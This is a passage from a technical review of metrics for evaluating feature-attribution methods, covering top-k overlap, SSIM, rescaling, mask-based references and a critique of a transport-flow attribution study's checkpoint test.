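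The score should also be compared with chance. Two random lists of k features out of d share a fraction k/d of their features on average. For three features out of four, that is 0.75, so F, the estimate with the lowest RAE, does worse than chance with an overlap of 0.67. For the top 10% of pixels in a large image, the chance level is 0.1, and the same overlap would be far above it.

Papers choose k in different ways. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compares explanations of text summaries, k starts at 2 and can rise with the length of the article. *Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark on time series, takes the top 10% of features and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. This is the Jaccard similarity, which gives F a score of 0.5 for k = 3 instead of 0.67. The recall measure for GUIDED-AP was a top-k overlap with k = 10.

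Estimate C has a perfect top-k overlap for every k, provided that the software breaks ties consistently, but a sign agreement of 0. The two metrics are therefore best reported together whenever an explanation distinguishes between what helped and what hurt. Sign agreement over all features counts a change from 0.01 to −0.01 as much as a change from 4 to −4, so when thousands of features are near zero, noise determines most of the signs. Counting only the top k features avoids this problem but requires choosing k.

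### Structural similarity for images

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch and averages the results. For one patch, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₑᵣ, it is

SSIM = [(2μₑμᵣ + c₁) / (μₑ² + μᵣ² + c₁)] × [(2σₑᵣ + c₂) / (σₑ² + σᵣ² + c₂)]

The first factor compares the average levels of the two patches and the second compares their patterns. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero and depend on the range of values. SSIM does respond to size, as E's score of 0.64 shows, but researchers often put maps on a common scale before applying it, which removes most of this effect.

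SSIM suits ordinary pictures, where no pixel is negative, but it can fail badly on signed attributions. When every sign in a patch is reversed, the score depends on whether the contributions average zero. If they don't, both factors are −1, ignoring the constants, and their product is 1, which is why C gets a perfect score. If they average zero, c₁ makes the first factor 1, and the score is −1.

The constants also inflate the scores of flat areas. A common setting for maps between 0 and 1 is c₂ = 0.0009. Two patches of unrelated noise with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01 then score 0.0009/0.0011 = 0.82. A nearly blank map with a few bright pixels can get a high average score because most of its patches are blank in the reference too.

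This may explain a result from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs on pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest, so the network learned to rely on the background. They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two references. The first gave full weight to the whole background and none to the animal. The second weighted that mask by an attribution for the background without an animal. SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, which produce squared values and variances, had by far the lowest scores against the first reference (0.063 and 0.075) but the highest against the second (0.89 and 0.98). Squaring concentrates a map on a few pixels, which makes it unlike a uniformly bright background but similar to another sparse map.

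#### Low similarity as a goal

Researchers also use SSIM to check whether an attribution depends on what the model has learned. They randomise the weights of the model's layers, starting from the output, and expect the attribution to change, so a low SSIM counts as a good result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that this test favours noisy attributions. Among maps with given patch averages and no negative covariance, the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated random maps. Normalising the maps by dividing them by a constant does not fix this problem.

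Binder and colleagues' experiments fit this result. Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method that usually gives clean-looking maps, did worse than plain gradients in the randomisation check but clearly better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction. They give a second reason for the discrepancy. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass should stay unimportant even when the later layers are randomised, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure.

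In a comparison with a trusted reference, a high SSIM is better, so noise does not make a method look better in this way. However, a low SSIM does not show whether the estimate is noisy or consistently wrong.

### Rescaling before the comparison

Many studies rescale attributions before applying a metric, and this can change a result more than the choice of metric does. The table shows what several common rescaling methods do to r and which of the six estimates they make indistinguishable from r.

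| Rescaling | r becomes | Estimates identical to r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, −2, 2, 1) | None |
| Divide by the L2 norm | (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | A, E |
| Divide by the sum | (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | A, C, E |
| Divide by the largest absolute value | (1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.25) | A, E |
| Scale positive and negative values separately | (1, −1, 0.5, 0.25) | A, E |
| Min–max | (1, 0, 0.67, 0.5) | A, E |
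| Absolute values | (4, 2, 2, 1) | C |
| Absolute values, then min–max | (1, 0.33, 0.33, 0) | A, C, E |

Dividing by the L2 norm distorts an attribution map the least, because it keeps signs, proportions and the position of zero. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) normalizes maps this way before measuring how much they change when the image changes slightly, so that methods with large outputs don't automatically look unstable.

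Dividing by the sum works for maps without negative values but is unsafe for signed ones. The sum of C is −5, so the division reverses all its signs and turns it into r. If positive and negative contributions cancel exactly, the sum is zero and the division is impossible.

*AttributionLab* (2023) divides positive values by the largest positive value and negative values by the size of the most negative one. This keeps every value between −1 and 1, which its recall formula needs because the reference values are at most 1. But debt then looks as important as income, and it would still get −1 if it had lowered the score by only 0.02 points.

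Min–max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. On signed attributions, this shifts the zero point, so debt, the only feature that hurt the applicant, gets 0 and savings gets 0.5. On absolute values, it sets the least important feature to exactly 0, so the 1 point from savings becomes 0. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids this by dividing absolute values by their maximum, and specifies that this is not min–max scaling.

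Taking absolute values is the most drastic step for a signed attribution. C, which reverses every sign, becomes (4, 2, 2, 1), the same as r, and its RAE falls from 2 to 0. With min–max scaling as well, A, C and E all have an RAE of 0, while F, the best estimate by the original RAE, rises from 0.17 to 0.32.

Binder and colleagues describe such a reversal in practice. Integrated Gradients failed the original randomisation check, which used absolute values, but passed when other researchers repeated the test with signed maps. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) takes the useful precaution of measuring the Euclidean distance between attributions with and without absolute values.

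The effect of a rescaling depends on the metric. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) studies models that predict where people will look in an image. One of its normalisations, histogram matching, gives two maps the same distribution of values while keeping the order of the pixels. Histogram matching generally left AUC, a score based on ranking pixels, unchanged but affected all the other metrics. Spearman and Kendall correlations also depend only on order, so a rescaling that keeps the order doesn't change them unless it creates or removes ties. Taking absolute values can change them because it can change the order.

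#### A benchmark without signs

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) benchmarks 13 attribution methods using 1,000 images, one convolutional network (CNN) and seven vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The benchmark takes the absolute values of the attributions and then applies min–max scaling. Its tests cover faithfulness, localisation, stability, concentration and the computation required, and none of them uses a reference attribution.

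They rescale because the methods' outputs differ greatly in size, and because gradient methods produce negative values while Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's late layers, does not. Using the same procedure for every method and classifier makes it harder to attribute their main finding, that the ranking of methods by localisation changed greatly between classifiers, to differences in preparation. The average Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.35, compared with an expected 0 for randomly shuffled rankings, and the correlation between the CNN and one of the transformers was 0.17.

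The procedure hides whether a region counted for or against the predicted class. Grad-CAM sets negative evidence to zero, but taking absolute values makes negative evidence from Integrated Gradients look like support. A patch that counts against the class can then be dark in the Grad-CAM map and bright in the Integrated Gradients map. Setting all negative values to zero would treat the two methods more alike, but it would discard the evidence against the class.

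Dropping the signs may be acceptable for localisation, since a region that counts against the class is still one the model uses. It is harder to justify for faithfulness correlation, which compares attributions with the change in the model's output after altering pixels. Removing evidence against a class should raise the class's score, but an unsigned map implies that the score will fall. The average correlations in the benchmark ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09 and did not separate the methods. Dropping the signs may have contributed to this, but so did the small number of trials. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 sets of pixels per image, and the correlations had a standard deviation between images of 0.22 to 0.25, about what 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would produce.

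### Which metric for which use

There are two good arguments for ignoring size. First, many people read an attribution as a ranking, and a heat map shows them little else. Second, different methods produce numbers in different units. Integrated Gradients attributions are in points of the model's score, while a local slope is in points per unit of input, so the distance between them has no clear meaning.

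The second argument is weaker for tabular data than for images. All the pixels in an image share a unit, so changing that unit multiplies every slope by the same factor, which cosine similarity ignores. In a credit model, switching income from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies only the income slope by 1,000. That changes the cosine, the rank correlations and the top-k list. Multiplying each slope by the feature's difference from the baseline before comparing them avoids this problem.

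The argument against ignoring size is that completeness gives it a meaning. Estimate E fails the completeness check but gets a perfect score on cosine similarity and the rank correlations. Size also distinguishes inputs from each other. After scaling to a norm of 1, an applicant whose features contributed a few thousandths of a point looks the same as one whose features contributed several points. If a method's units are arbitrary, a compromise is to fit one scaling factor for the whole test set, which removes the units but preserves the differences between inputs.

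For an algorithm that approximates a defined quantity, such as a Shapley value, RAE is the natural main metric, and cosine similarity helps show whether the attributions are wrong in size or in pattern. Ancona and colleagues similarly combine root mean squared error, which measures the size of the errors, with Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings. When there are only a few features and their full order matters, Kendall's correlation is easier to interpret than Spearman's. Top-k overlap is usually more informative than either when there are thousands of features, especially if the study reports several values of k and the overlap expected by chance.

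Cosine similarity of signed maps is well suited to comparing patterns across a whole image. SSIM is better reserved for judging whether two maps without negative values look alike. Pearson correlation makes sense if a method adds an arbitrary constant to every feature's attribution, but otherwise cosine similarity is safer because it leaves zero attributions at zero.

A lender that must state its reasons for a refusal should compare only the features that lowered the score and set k to the number of reasons it will give. In the credit example, the reference list contains only debt. A, B, E and F also list only debt, while C lists income, years in the job and savings instead.

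## References that only mark which features matter

Many references contain no sizes. They are masks, with a 1 for each feature that matters and a 0 for each that does not, and sometimes a −1 for a feature that should count against the prediction. Masks come from four main sources:

- *Human annotations*, where people outline the object in a photograph or underline the words that justify a label.
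- *Planted signals*, where researchers put a pattern at a known place in the data and train a model on it. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, presents software that does this for time series and records the pattern's window as the mask.
- *Composite images*, where each class has its own region of the picture.
- *Hand-built networks*, where researchers set the weights themselves and so know what the network uses.

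### Precision, recall and mass inside the region

Suppose an image has six pixels, the mask is m = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and a method returns the attribution a = (5, 3, 0.4, 1, −0.6, 0).

Precision and recall require a list of selected features, usually the k with the largest absolute values. Precision is the share of selected features that the mask marks, and recall is the share of marked features on the list. With k = 2, the list contains pixels 1 and 2, so precision is 1 and recall is 2/3. With k = 3, the list also contains pixel 4, and precision and recall are both 2/3. Selecting all six pixels gives a recall of 1 but a precision of ½, so neither number is much use alone. The F₁ score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

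The share of attribution mass inside the marked region needs no k:

mass inside = Σ_marked |aᵢ| / Σ_all |aᵢ| = 8.4/10 = 0.84

Multiplying the attribution by a constant leaves this share unchanged. An attribution that treats all pixels alike scores 0.5 here because the region covers half of the image. If the region covered 80%, the same attribution would score 0.8, so 0.84 would be less impressive. An attribution that puts everything on pixel 1 scores a perfect 1 although it misses two marked pixels. The share also doesn't detect wrong signs, because it uses absolute values.

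### Why a relative error norm is the wrong measure

It is tempting to treat the mask as a numerical reference and calculate ‖a − m‖₂ / ‖m‖₂. But a 1 in a mask only means "relevant". It is not one point of the model's score, so the result depends on how the attribution is rescaled:

| Rescaling of a | Relative error against m | Mass inside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.69 | 0.84 |
| Divide by the sum of absolute values | 0.75 | 0.84 |
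| Divide by the largest absolute value | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Scale positive and negative values separately | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Without rescaling, the attribution has a much larger error than an all-zero attribution, whose error is 1. No single scaling factor can bring the error below 0.58, because the mask gives pixels 1, 2 and 3 the same value. If the model relies on pixel 1 far more than on pixel 3, the error norm penalises the attribution for correctly showing that difference.

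The last row uses the scaling from *AttributionLab*, which turns the largest positive value into 1 and the most negative into −1. The main test in *AttributionLab* is a hand-built network that classifies images by which of four colours covers the most pixels. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and converts the counts into probabilities. The mask is 1 for pixels of the winning colour, −1 for pixels of the other three and 0 for the background.

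A smaller version of this task shows why some scaling is necessary. Suppose an image has three pixels of the winning colour and one of the losing colour, and the baseline is plain background. The exact Shapley values for the winner's probability are 0.184 for each winning pixel and −0.171 for the losing one. Against the mask (1, 1, 1, −1), these exact values have a relative error of 0.82. Separate scaling turns them into the mask and reduces the error to zero.

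The same step does harm when a method gives slightly negative values to irrelevant pixels. In the six-pixel example, it stretches −0.6 to −1 while shrinking 5 to 1. The mass inside the region falls from 0.84 to 0.58, whereas scaling all the attributions by a common factor would leave it unchanged. *AttributionLab* scales the attributions before calculating its "soft" precision, which for a 0/1 mask is the mass inside the region, so this distortion can affect its scores.

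### Whether the model uses the marked features

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. An attribution method is supposed to find the features that influence the prediction, but most masks are based on knowledge of the data. A model can predict the correct label using features outside the mask, so a low score may result from which features the model uses rather than from an error in the attribution method.

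This objection applies most strongly to human annotations. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that an outline of a bird is a poor reference if the classifier also uses the branches and sky around it. Its test images place simple shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds carry no information about the class, so the paper counts any attribution there as an error. This reference still doesn't show whether the network uses a whole square or only its corners.

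Planting a signal does not guarantee that a model will use it. *AttributionLab* shows this with a network trained on two images, one per class, each with a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, but when the researchers showed it the objects separately, it scored 100% on the edge objects and 50%, no better than guessing, on the central ones. A mask that marked both objects would penalise an attribution for correctly assigning no importance to the central object.

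Correlated features cause the opposite problem, in which the model uses something outside the mask. In Adebayo and colleagues' test with birds and dogs, the references marked only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate when given either the background or the animal alone. Attribution to the animal may therefore have been correct.

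### Checking what a trained model uses

One answer is to test the model before testing the attributions. Yang and Kim (2019) did this for the BAM benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects from ten classes into photographs of ten kinds of scene, making 100,000 images, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy to 9.7%, about chance, but raised the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%.

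Yang and Kim measured how much more attribution the object's region received in the object network than in the scene network. Requiring only low attribution on the object in the scene network would have let an all-zero map pass, and would not have accounted for the different scales that methods use. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the pixel-based methods. In a related test, the researchers varied how useful a pasted dog was for recognising the scene. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed little, and the dog's edges stayed visible throughout.

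Zhou and colleagues went further and made the original features useless for predicting the label. They randomly assigned labels to photographs of two similar bird species, then altered only the images with a positive label, for example by blurring part of the picture or adding a watermark. A network that does well on new images must therefore be using the alteration. They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 had a test accuracy above 95%.

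For those networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. The methods often did better when the evidence was a visible watermark than when it was a missing one. The mask has to cover both kinds of evidence, because if positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a model can identify a negative image by its empty top edge.

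They also tested attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network was more than 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

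High accuracy does not quite justify an expected share of 100%. It means that the rest of the input rarely changes the decision, but the rest can still affect the score. For example, a network could add 10 points for a watermark and up to 2 for patterns in the feathers, and still classify every image correctly. A faithful attribution would then give the feathers some credit.

Another option is to replace the mask with measurements. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on a set of computer-generated bird images in which researchers can cleanly remove a wing or beak and record how the model's output changes. This gives a numerical reference for each part that reflects the model's behavior, even if the model doesn't use the part that defines the class. But it is a form of leave-one-out, so it can still understate the importance of redundant parts.

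### Networks whose workings are known

The doubt largely disappears if the network cannot use anything outside the marked region. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele start from a common test on a grid of four images from different classes. The score is the share of positive attribution inside the cell whose class is being explained. In an ordinary network, all four cells can influence the output, so if a grid contains two breeds of dog, both images may count as evidence for either breed.

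Rao and colleagues therefore passed each cell through the network separately and gave it its own classifier, so any attribution to another cell was certainly wrong. Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected cell is zero. Grad-CAM did worse when two cells contained the same class. It averages gradients over the whole grid, so it assigned attribution to both cells even though only one could affect the output. The test cannot show whether attributions within the connected cell are correct.

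Hand-built networks can settle that too. The colour-counting network in *AttributionLab* uses every coloured pixel, and each pixel adds the same amount to its colour's count. The researchers counted a method as passing if its F₁ score was at least 0.5:

- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when signs did not count and failed when they did.
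- LIME scores groups of neighbouring pixels, so its result depended on the software that formed the groups. It passed with two of three programs and failed with the other.
- Integrated Gradients passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey, as its baseline. It failed with black.

Integrated Gradients fails with a black baseline, but its attributions may still be calculated correctly. The researchers had made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, including black, to imitate trained networks. Changing a background pixel from black to dark grey can therefore change the output, and Integrated Gradients has to account for that change, but the mask assumes a different baseline.

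The same network was also used to check two tests that need no reference, insertion and deletion. With the unpredictable response switched on, the insertion test's ranking of eight attribution methods had a Spearman correlation of only 0.02 with their ranking against the mask, and the deletion test's ranking had a correlation of 0.47. With the response switched off, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61. This supports the concern that such tests partly measure how a model reacts to strange inputs, although only eight methods were compared and the separate scaling may have affected the ranking against the mask.

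### Two benchmarks from 2026

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tests a new attribution method on artificial tables with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. The method multiplies the gradient by a matrix that summarises gradients across the training data, which is meant to filter out noise, and then multiplies the result by each feature's difference from its average. One measure is noise mass, the share of attribution on the irrelevant features, which equals 1 minus the mass inside the region. The last row shows the score of an attribution that treats all features equally.

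| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Gradient × input | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| Equal attribution | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

AGOP-IxG has the lowest noise mass on every task. On the linear task, LIME has slightly better top-k precision, 0.915 against 0.895, but more than twice the noise mass. LIME usually ranks the right features first but also assigns small attributions to many irrelevant ones.

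The reference comes from the formula that generated the labels, not from the trained network. Katakam scores only correctly classified examples, reasoning that the network may use other features when it is wrong. But a correct answer does not prove that the network used the right features. On the two nonlinear tasks, it fitted its training data perfectly, even though random noise had changed some of the labels. It may well have used the irrelevant features to memorise those cases. If so, some of the noise mass correctly describes the network, and a method that filters it out scores better by leaving out features the network uses.

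In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) avoid this uncertainty by designing the network so that half of each test image cannot affect the prediction. They study models that predict a direction, such as where a person is looking, by producing a vector and then applying a fixed final step that keeps its direction and discards its length. One branch of the network determines the direction from the left half of the image, and a separate branch processes the right half, which affects only the length. All of the attribution should therefore fall on the left half.

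Maps based only on changes in direction put at least 99.96% of their mass on the left half. Grad-CAM maps based on the raw vector put 49.8% there when the task was to predict an angle, and 28.1% when it was to predict a direction in three-dimensional space. In the three-dimensional task, 72% of the mass lay on pixels that could not affect the prediction. The Grad-CAM maps are calculated correctly, but they explain the raw vector, which the right half does change, instead of its direction.

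The benchmark also shows that a near-zero denominator can distort the mass share. One control map should have had all its mass on the right, but its share on the left averaged 0.092. On 46 of 500 images, the map was zero on the right and had only rounding error on the left, so its left share was computed as 1.

#### The price of certainty

Separate branches are unusual in practice, and the result changed without them. When Bin Zaqy and Bent trained an ordinary network that saw both halves, the two kinds of Grad-CAM map had almost the same share on the left in the angle task, 0.804 for the raw vector and 0.802 for the direction. But this network could use the right half, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 20% is error. It also differed in depth and other details, so the cause of the change is uncertain.

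In a more controlled experiment, they fed increasing amounts of information from the left half into the branch that sets the length. The branch that sets the direction still received only the left half, so the mask stayed valid. With plain gradients this time, the gap between the two kinds of map shrank from 0.63 to 0.40. Testing a method on a fully separated network can therefore lead to the right conclusion about the method but exaggerate how large its errors would be elsewhere.

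*AttributionLab* has a similar limitation. Its networks have conventional layers, but they do not fully resemble trained ones, and none are transformers. The paper therefore uses the test only to reject methods. A method that fails on one suitable network does not work on all of them, but passing proves little. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers who want to explain a particular model first train a similar one that is certain to use a known feature, then check that the planned attribution method finds it.

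## A reference checkpoint in place of an oracle: the transport-flow study

Masks are most trustworthy for networks built around them. For an ordinary trained classifier, Zhang and colleagues use a reference checkpoint instead. Their attribution method follows a path that solves an optimal transport problem. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for images, so they train a network to approximate the path and compare its earlier checkpoints with a well-trained one.

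### A path chosen by optimal transport

Let γ be any path that starts at a baseline at time 0 and reaches the input at time 1. The attribution of feature i along it is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ] × [dγᵢ(t)/dt] dt

This is Integrated Gradients with any path allowed in place of the straight line. The path still has to be chosen, and Zhang and colleagues want that choice to be based on the data, not on the user's taste or the classifier under study.

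A flow turns a simple distribution, such as noise images whose pixels are independent draws from a normal distribution, into the distribution of real photographs. It gives every point a velocity at every moment, and a noise image that follows these velocities from time 0 to time 1 becomes a photograph. The full set of velocities is called the velocity field.

Many flows connect the same two distributions. Optimal transport selects the one with the least kinetic action, which is the squared speed averaged over all points and all times. This flow pairs noise images with photographs to minimize the average squared distance within pairs, and moves each noise image to its photograph in a straight line at constant speed. The word "geodesic" refers to the shortest route between the two distributions, not between two images.

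To explain a photograph, the method follows the flow backward to the photograph's noise partner, which serves as that photograph's own baseline. It then goes forward again in small steps, 50 by default, and at each step multiplies the classifier's gradient by the change in each pixel.

An example with two features shows what the oracle looks like. In the noise, both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The data have the same distribution except that the first feature has mean 3, so the optimal flow shifts every point by 3 along that feature. Suppose the model's score is x₁x₂ and the input is (3, 1). Its partner in the noise is (0, 1), and only x₁ changes along the path, so the oracle is (3, 0). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (1.5, 1.5).

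Zhang and colleagues point out that because the ideal paths are straight, the ideal attribution is just Integrated Gradients with a baseline chosen by optimal transport. They used a subset of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, to test how much the baseline and the shape of the path each contribute. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Path | Baseline | Deletion, black | Deletion, blur | Insertion |
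|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Usual choice | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Learned flow | From the flow | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Straight | From the flow | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

Most of the gain comes from the new baseline. Once the baseline is fixed, following the learned path instead of a straight line makes little difference. An approximation to the oracle therefore needs, above all, to pair each photograph with the right noise image.

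### Rectified Flow and Reflow

The learned flow comes from Rectified Flow, a method that *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) introduced for generating images. Training picks a random point on the straight line from a randomly drawn noise image to a randomly drawn photograph. A network takes the point and its time as input and learns to predict the velocity along the line, which is the photograph minus the noise image.

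Lines from many different pairs pass through the same point, so the network can at best predict their average velocity. Following these averages produces curved paths that still end in the right distribution. *Flow Straight and Fast* proves that the average distance between start and end points is no greater under the new pairing than under the random one, for any convex measure of distance. Other pairings may have a smaller average distance.

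Hertrich, Chambolle and Delon (2025), in *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport*, derive the exact velocity field for normal distributions. In the two-feature case, it takes the point (0, 1) along

(3t, √(1 − 2t + 2t²))

The second feature falls from 1 to 0.71 halfway along the path, then returns to 1. It falls because the midpoint of a random pair is an average of two independent draws, and averages vary less than single draws. The path ends at the correct point, (3, 1), but x₂ moved while x₁ was changing, and the two features interact. The attribution is therefore (2.43, 0.57) instead of (3, 0), which gives an RAE of 0.27.

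More training would not help, because this is the exact solution of the training problem. Even a perfectly converged one-round flow is 27% away from the oracle in this example.

Reflow fixes this by running the first flow to get pairs of start and end points, then training a second flow on these pairs instead of random ones. In this example, the first flow pairs (0, 1) with (3, 1), (2, −1) with (5, −1), and so on. The lines joining these pairs are all parallel, so there are no conflicting velocities to average, and the second flow is exactly optimal. Zhang and colleagues call the first flow 1-RF, the flow after one Reflow 2-RF, and the flow after two Reflows 3-RF.

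### How errors in the flow reach the attribution

Zhang and colleagues prove that a good velocity field gives a good attribution. Suppose the learned velocity is within η of the ideal velocity at every time and at every point of a region that contains both the ideal path and the learned one. (The paper writes ε for η, but ε here is the normalisation constant.) Then there is a constant C such that, for every feature,

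|eᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ Cη

The proof has two steps. Both paths end at the input, and going backward in time they drift apart, at first because the velocities differ by up to η, and then also because the ideal velocity changes from place to place. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gap between the paths stays below η(e^L − 1)/L. The second step adds up the consequences for the attribution, since the learned path meets slightly different slopes and moves at slightly different speeds. Let G be the largest norm of the classifier's gradient, H the most that this gradient can change per unit of distance, and V the top speed on the learned path. One constant that works is

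C = (G + HV)(e^L − 1)/L

The last factor is 1.7 when L is 1, 29 when L is 5 and about 2,200 when L is 10, so the guarantee weakens quickly for fields that vary sharply. The proof also needs H to be finite. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, and a gradient that jumps has no finite H.

#### The bound as a relative error

If each of d features is off by at most Cη, the L2 norm of the whole error is at most √d·Cη. Dividing by the norm of the oracle, and leaving out ε, gives

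RAE ≤ √d·Cη / ‖o‖₂

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. If Cη is 0.001, the bound on the RAE is 0.055 when the oracle has a norm of 1, and 5.5 when it has a norm of 0.01. An attribution of all zeros has an RAE of 1 in both cases, so a bound of 5.5 is too loose to be useful.

The factor √d is avoidable, because the same two steps bound the norm of the whole error vector by Cη, with the C above, which gives RAE ≤ Cη/‖o‖₂. This improves the second bound from 5.5 to 0.1, but the bound still grows without limit as ‖o‖₂ approaches zero. On images, ‖o‖₂ is unknown, and η cannot be measured without the ideal field. The theorem therefore supports the claim that better flows lead to better attributions in the limit, but it does not quantify the error of any actual flow.

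#### A worst case that the paths never meet

The two-feature example shows how loose the bound can be. The ideal velocity is (3, 0) everywhere, so L is 0 and the last factor in C becomes 1. G and V are both 3.16 and H is 1, which makes C about 6.3. The largest velocity error in the region is also 3.16. The theorem therefore allows an error of 20, or an RAE of 6.7, while the actual RAE is 0.27.

Part of the slack arises because the largest velocity error, 3.16, occurs far from both paths. It occurs at time 0 at the point (3, 1), where the one-round field has velocity (0, −1), while both paths are at (0, 1). Along the learned path, the root-mean-square velocity error is only 0.66. An experiment that samples velocities along paths measures something like this smaller error, so it can't confirm or refute a bound that depends on the largest one.

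### The Gaussian test, where the oracle is known

Optimal transport between two normal distributions has an exact formula, which Zhang and colleagues used to test their method with ten features. The noise was standard normal, and the target was a normal distribution with correlated features. They trained each kind of flow with five random seeds and measured its relative field error, which is built like the RAE. This error is the norm of the difference between the learned and ideal velocities along the learned path, divided by the norm of the ideal velocities.

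| Flow | Relative field error | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| One round (1-RF) | 0.2933 | 0.0050 |
| After one Reflow (2-RF) | 0.00284 | 0.00014 |
| After two Reflows (3-RF) | 0.00276 | 0.00008 |

The first Reflow cut the error by a factor of about 100, and the second barely reduced it further. The excess kinetic action and the bending of the paths fell by similar factors. Much of the 0.29 probably comes from one-round training itself rather than from a badly trained network, because even the exact one-round field in the two-feature example has a relative field error of 0.22.

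Zhang and colleagues also computed attributions along each flow's paths and compared them with the attribution along the optimal path. The function they explained is the sum of the features' sines and a multiple of the product of every pair of features. Unlike the function in the purely additive sine test, it has interactions, so a wrong path can produce a wrong attribution. The flows with smaller field errors had smaller attribution errors.

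This is good evidence because r equals o here, so the RAE is a true error. It shows that the training procedure can reliably recover a known optimal field to within 0.3% across seeds, and that the attribution improves as the field does. A bug in the code or a badly unstable integration would probably have shown up.

It is much less clear whether the result carries over to images, because Gaussians are an unusually easy case. Hertrich and colleagues prove that a single round of Rectified Flow produces the optimal pairing between two independent normal distributions if they vary along the same axes (their covariance matrices share eigenvectors). Standard normal noise varies equally in every direction, so it meets this condition for any Gaussian target, however strongly the target's features are correlated.

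In the Gaussian test, an exactly trained one-round flow already connects every input to the right baseline, so Reflow only has to straighten the route between them. On CIFAR-10, the route hardly mattered, but the choice of baseline did. The Gaussian test therefore shows that Reflow can fix the less important of the two faults. It can't show whether Reflow fixes the other, since the one-round flow has no wrong pairings to correct.

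### The checkpoint test

For images there is no formula for the optimal field. Zhang and colleagues instead take a converged checkpoint of the flow, which they call a "practical oracle", and compare earlier checkpoints with it. For each image they compute two numbers per checkpoint:

- the field mismatch, which is the relative field error with the reference checkpoint's velocities in place of the ideal ones
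- the RAE, with the reference checkpoint's attribution as r.

They then correlate the two numbers across checkpoints. The median Pearson correlation over images is above 0.95. They conclude that the flow's quality controls the attribution's reliability, but describe the test as one of "agreement with a learned reference" and say the plots are "not meant to show a universal linear law".

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The field mismatch and the attribution error are both large early in training, and both are zero at the reference checkpoint because it is compared with itself. Quantities that start high and end at zero tend to correlate, whether or not one affects the other. Suppose the field mismatch over six checkpoints is 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, while the attribution error falls evenly from 1 to 0. Their correlation is 0.92, even though the two curves have different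 shapes.

A correlation also doesn't measure the slope. It would be the same whether a mismatch of 0.1 changed the attribution by 1% or by 100%, so it gives no estimate of C. And a median above 0.95 doesn't show how low the correlation was for the worse half of the images.

The larger gap is between the reference and the oracle. The following invented training run continues the two-feature example, where the oracle is (3, 0) and a perfectly trained one-round flow gives (2.43, 0.57).

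| Checkpoint | Attribution | Field mismatch with reference | RAE against reference | RAE against oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2.83, 0.17) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Second | (2.63, 0.37) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Third | (2.53, 0.47) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Reference | (2.43, 0.57) | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

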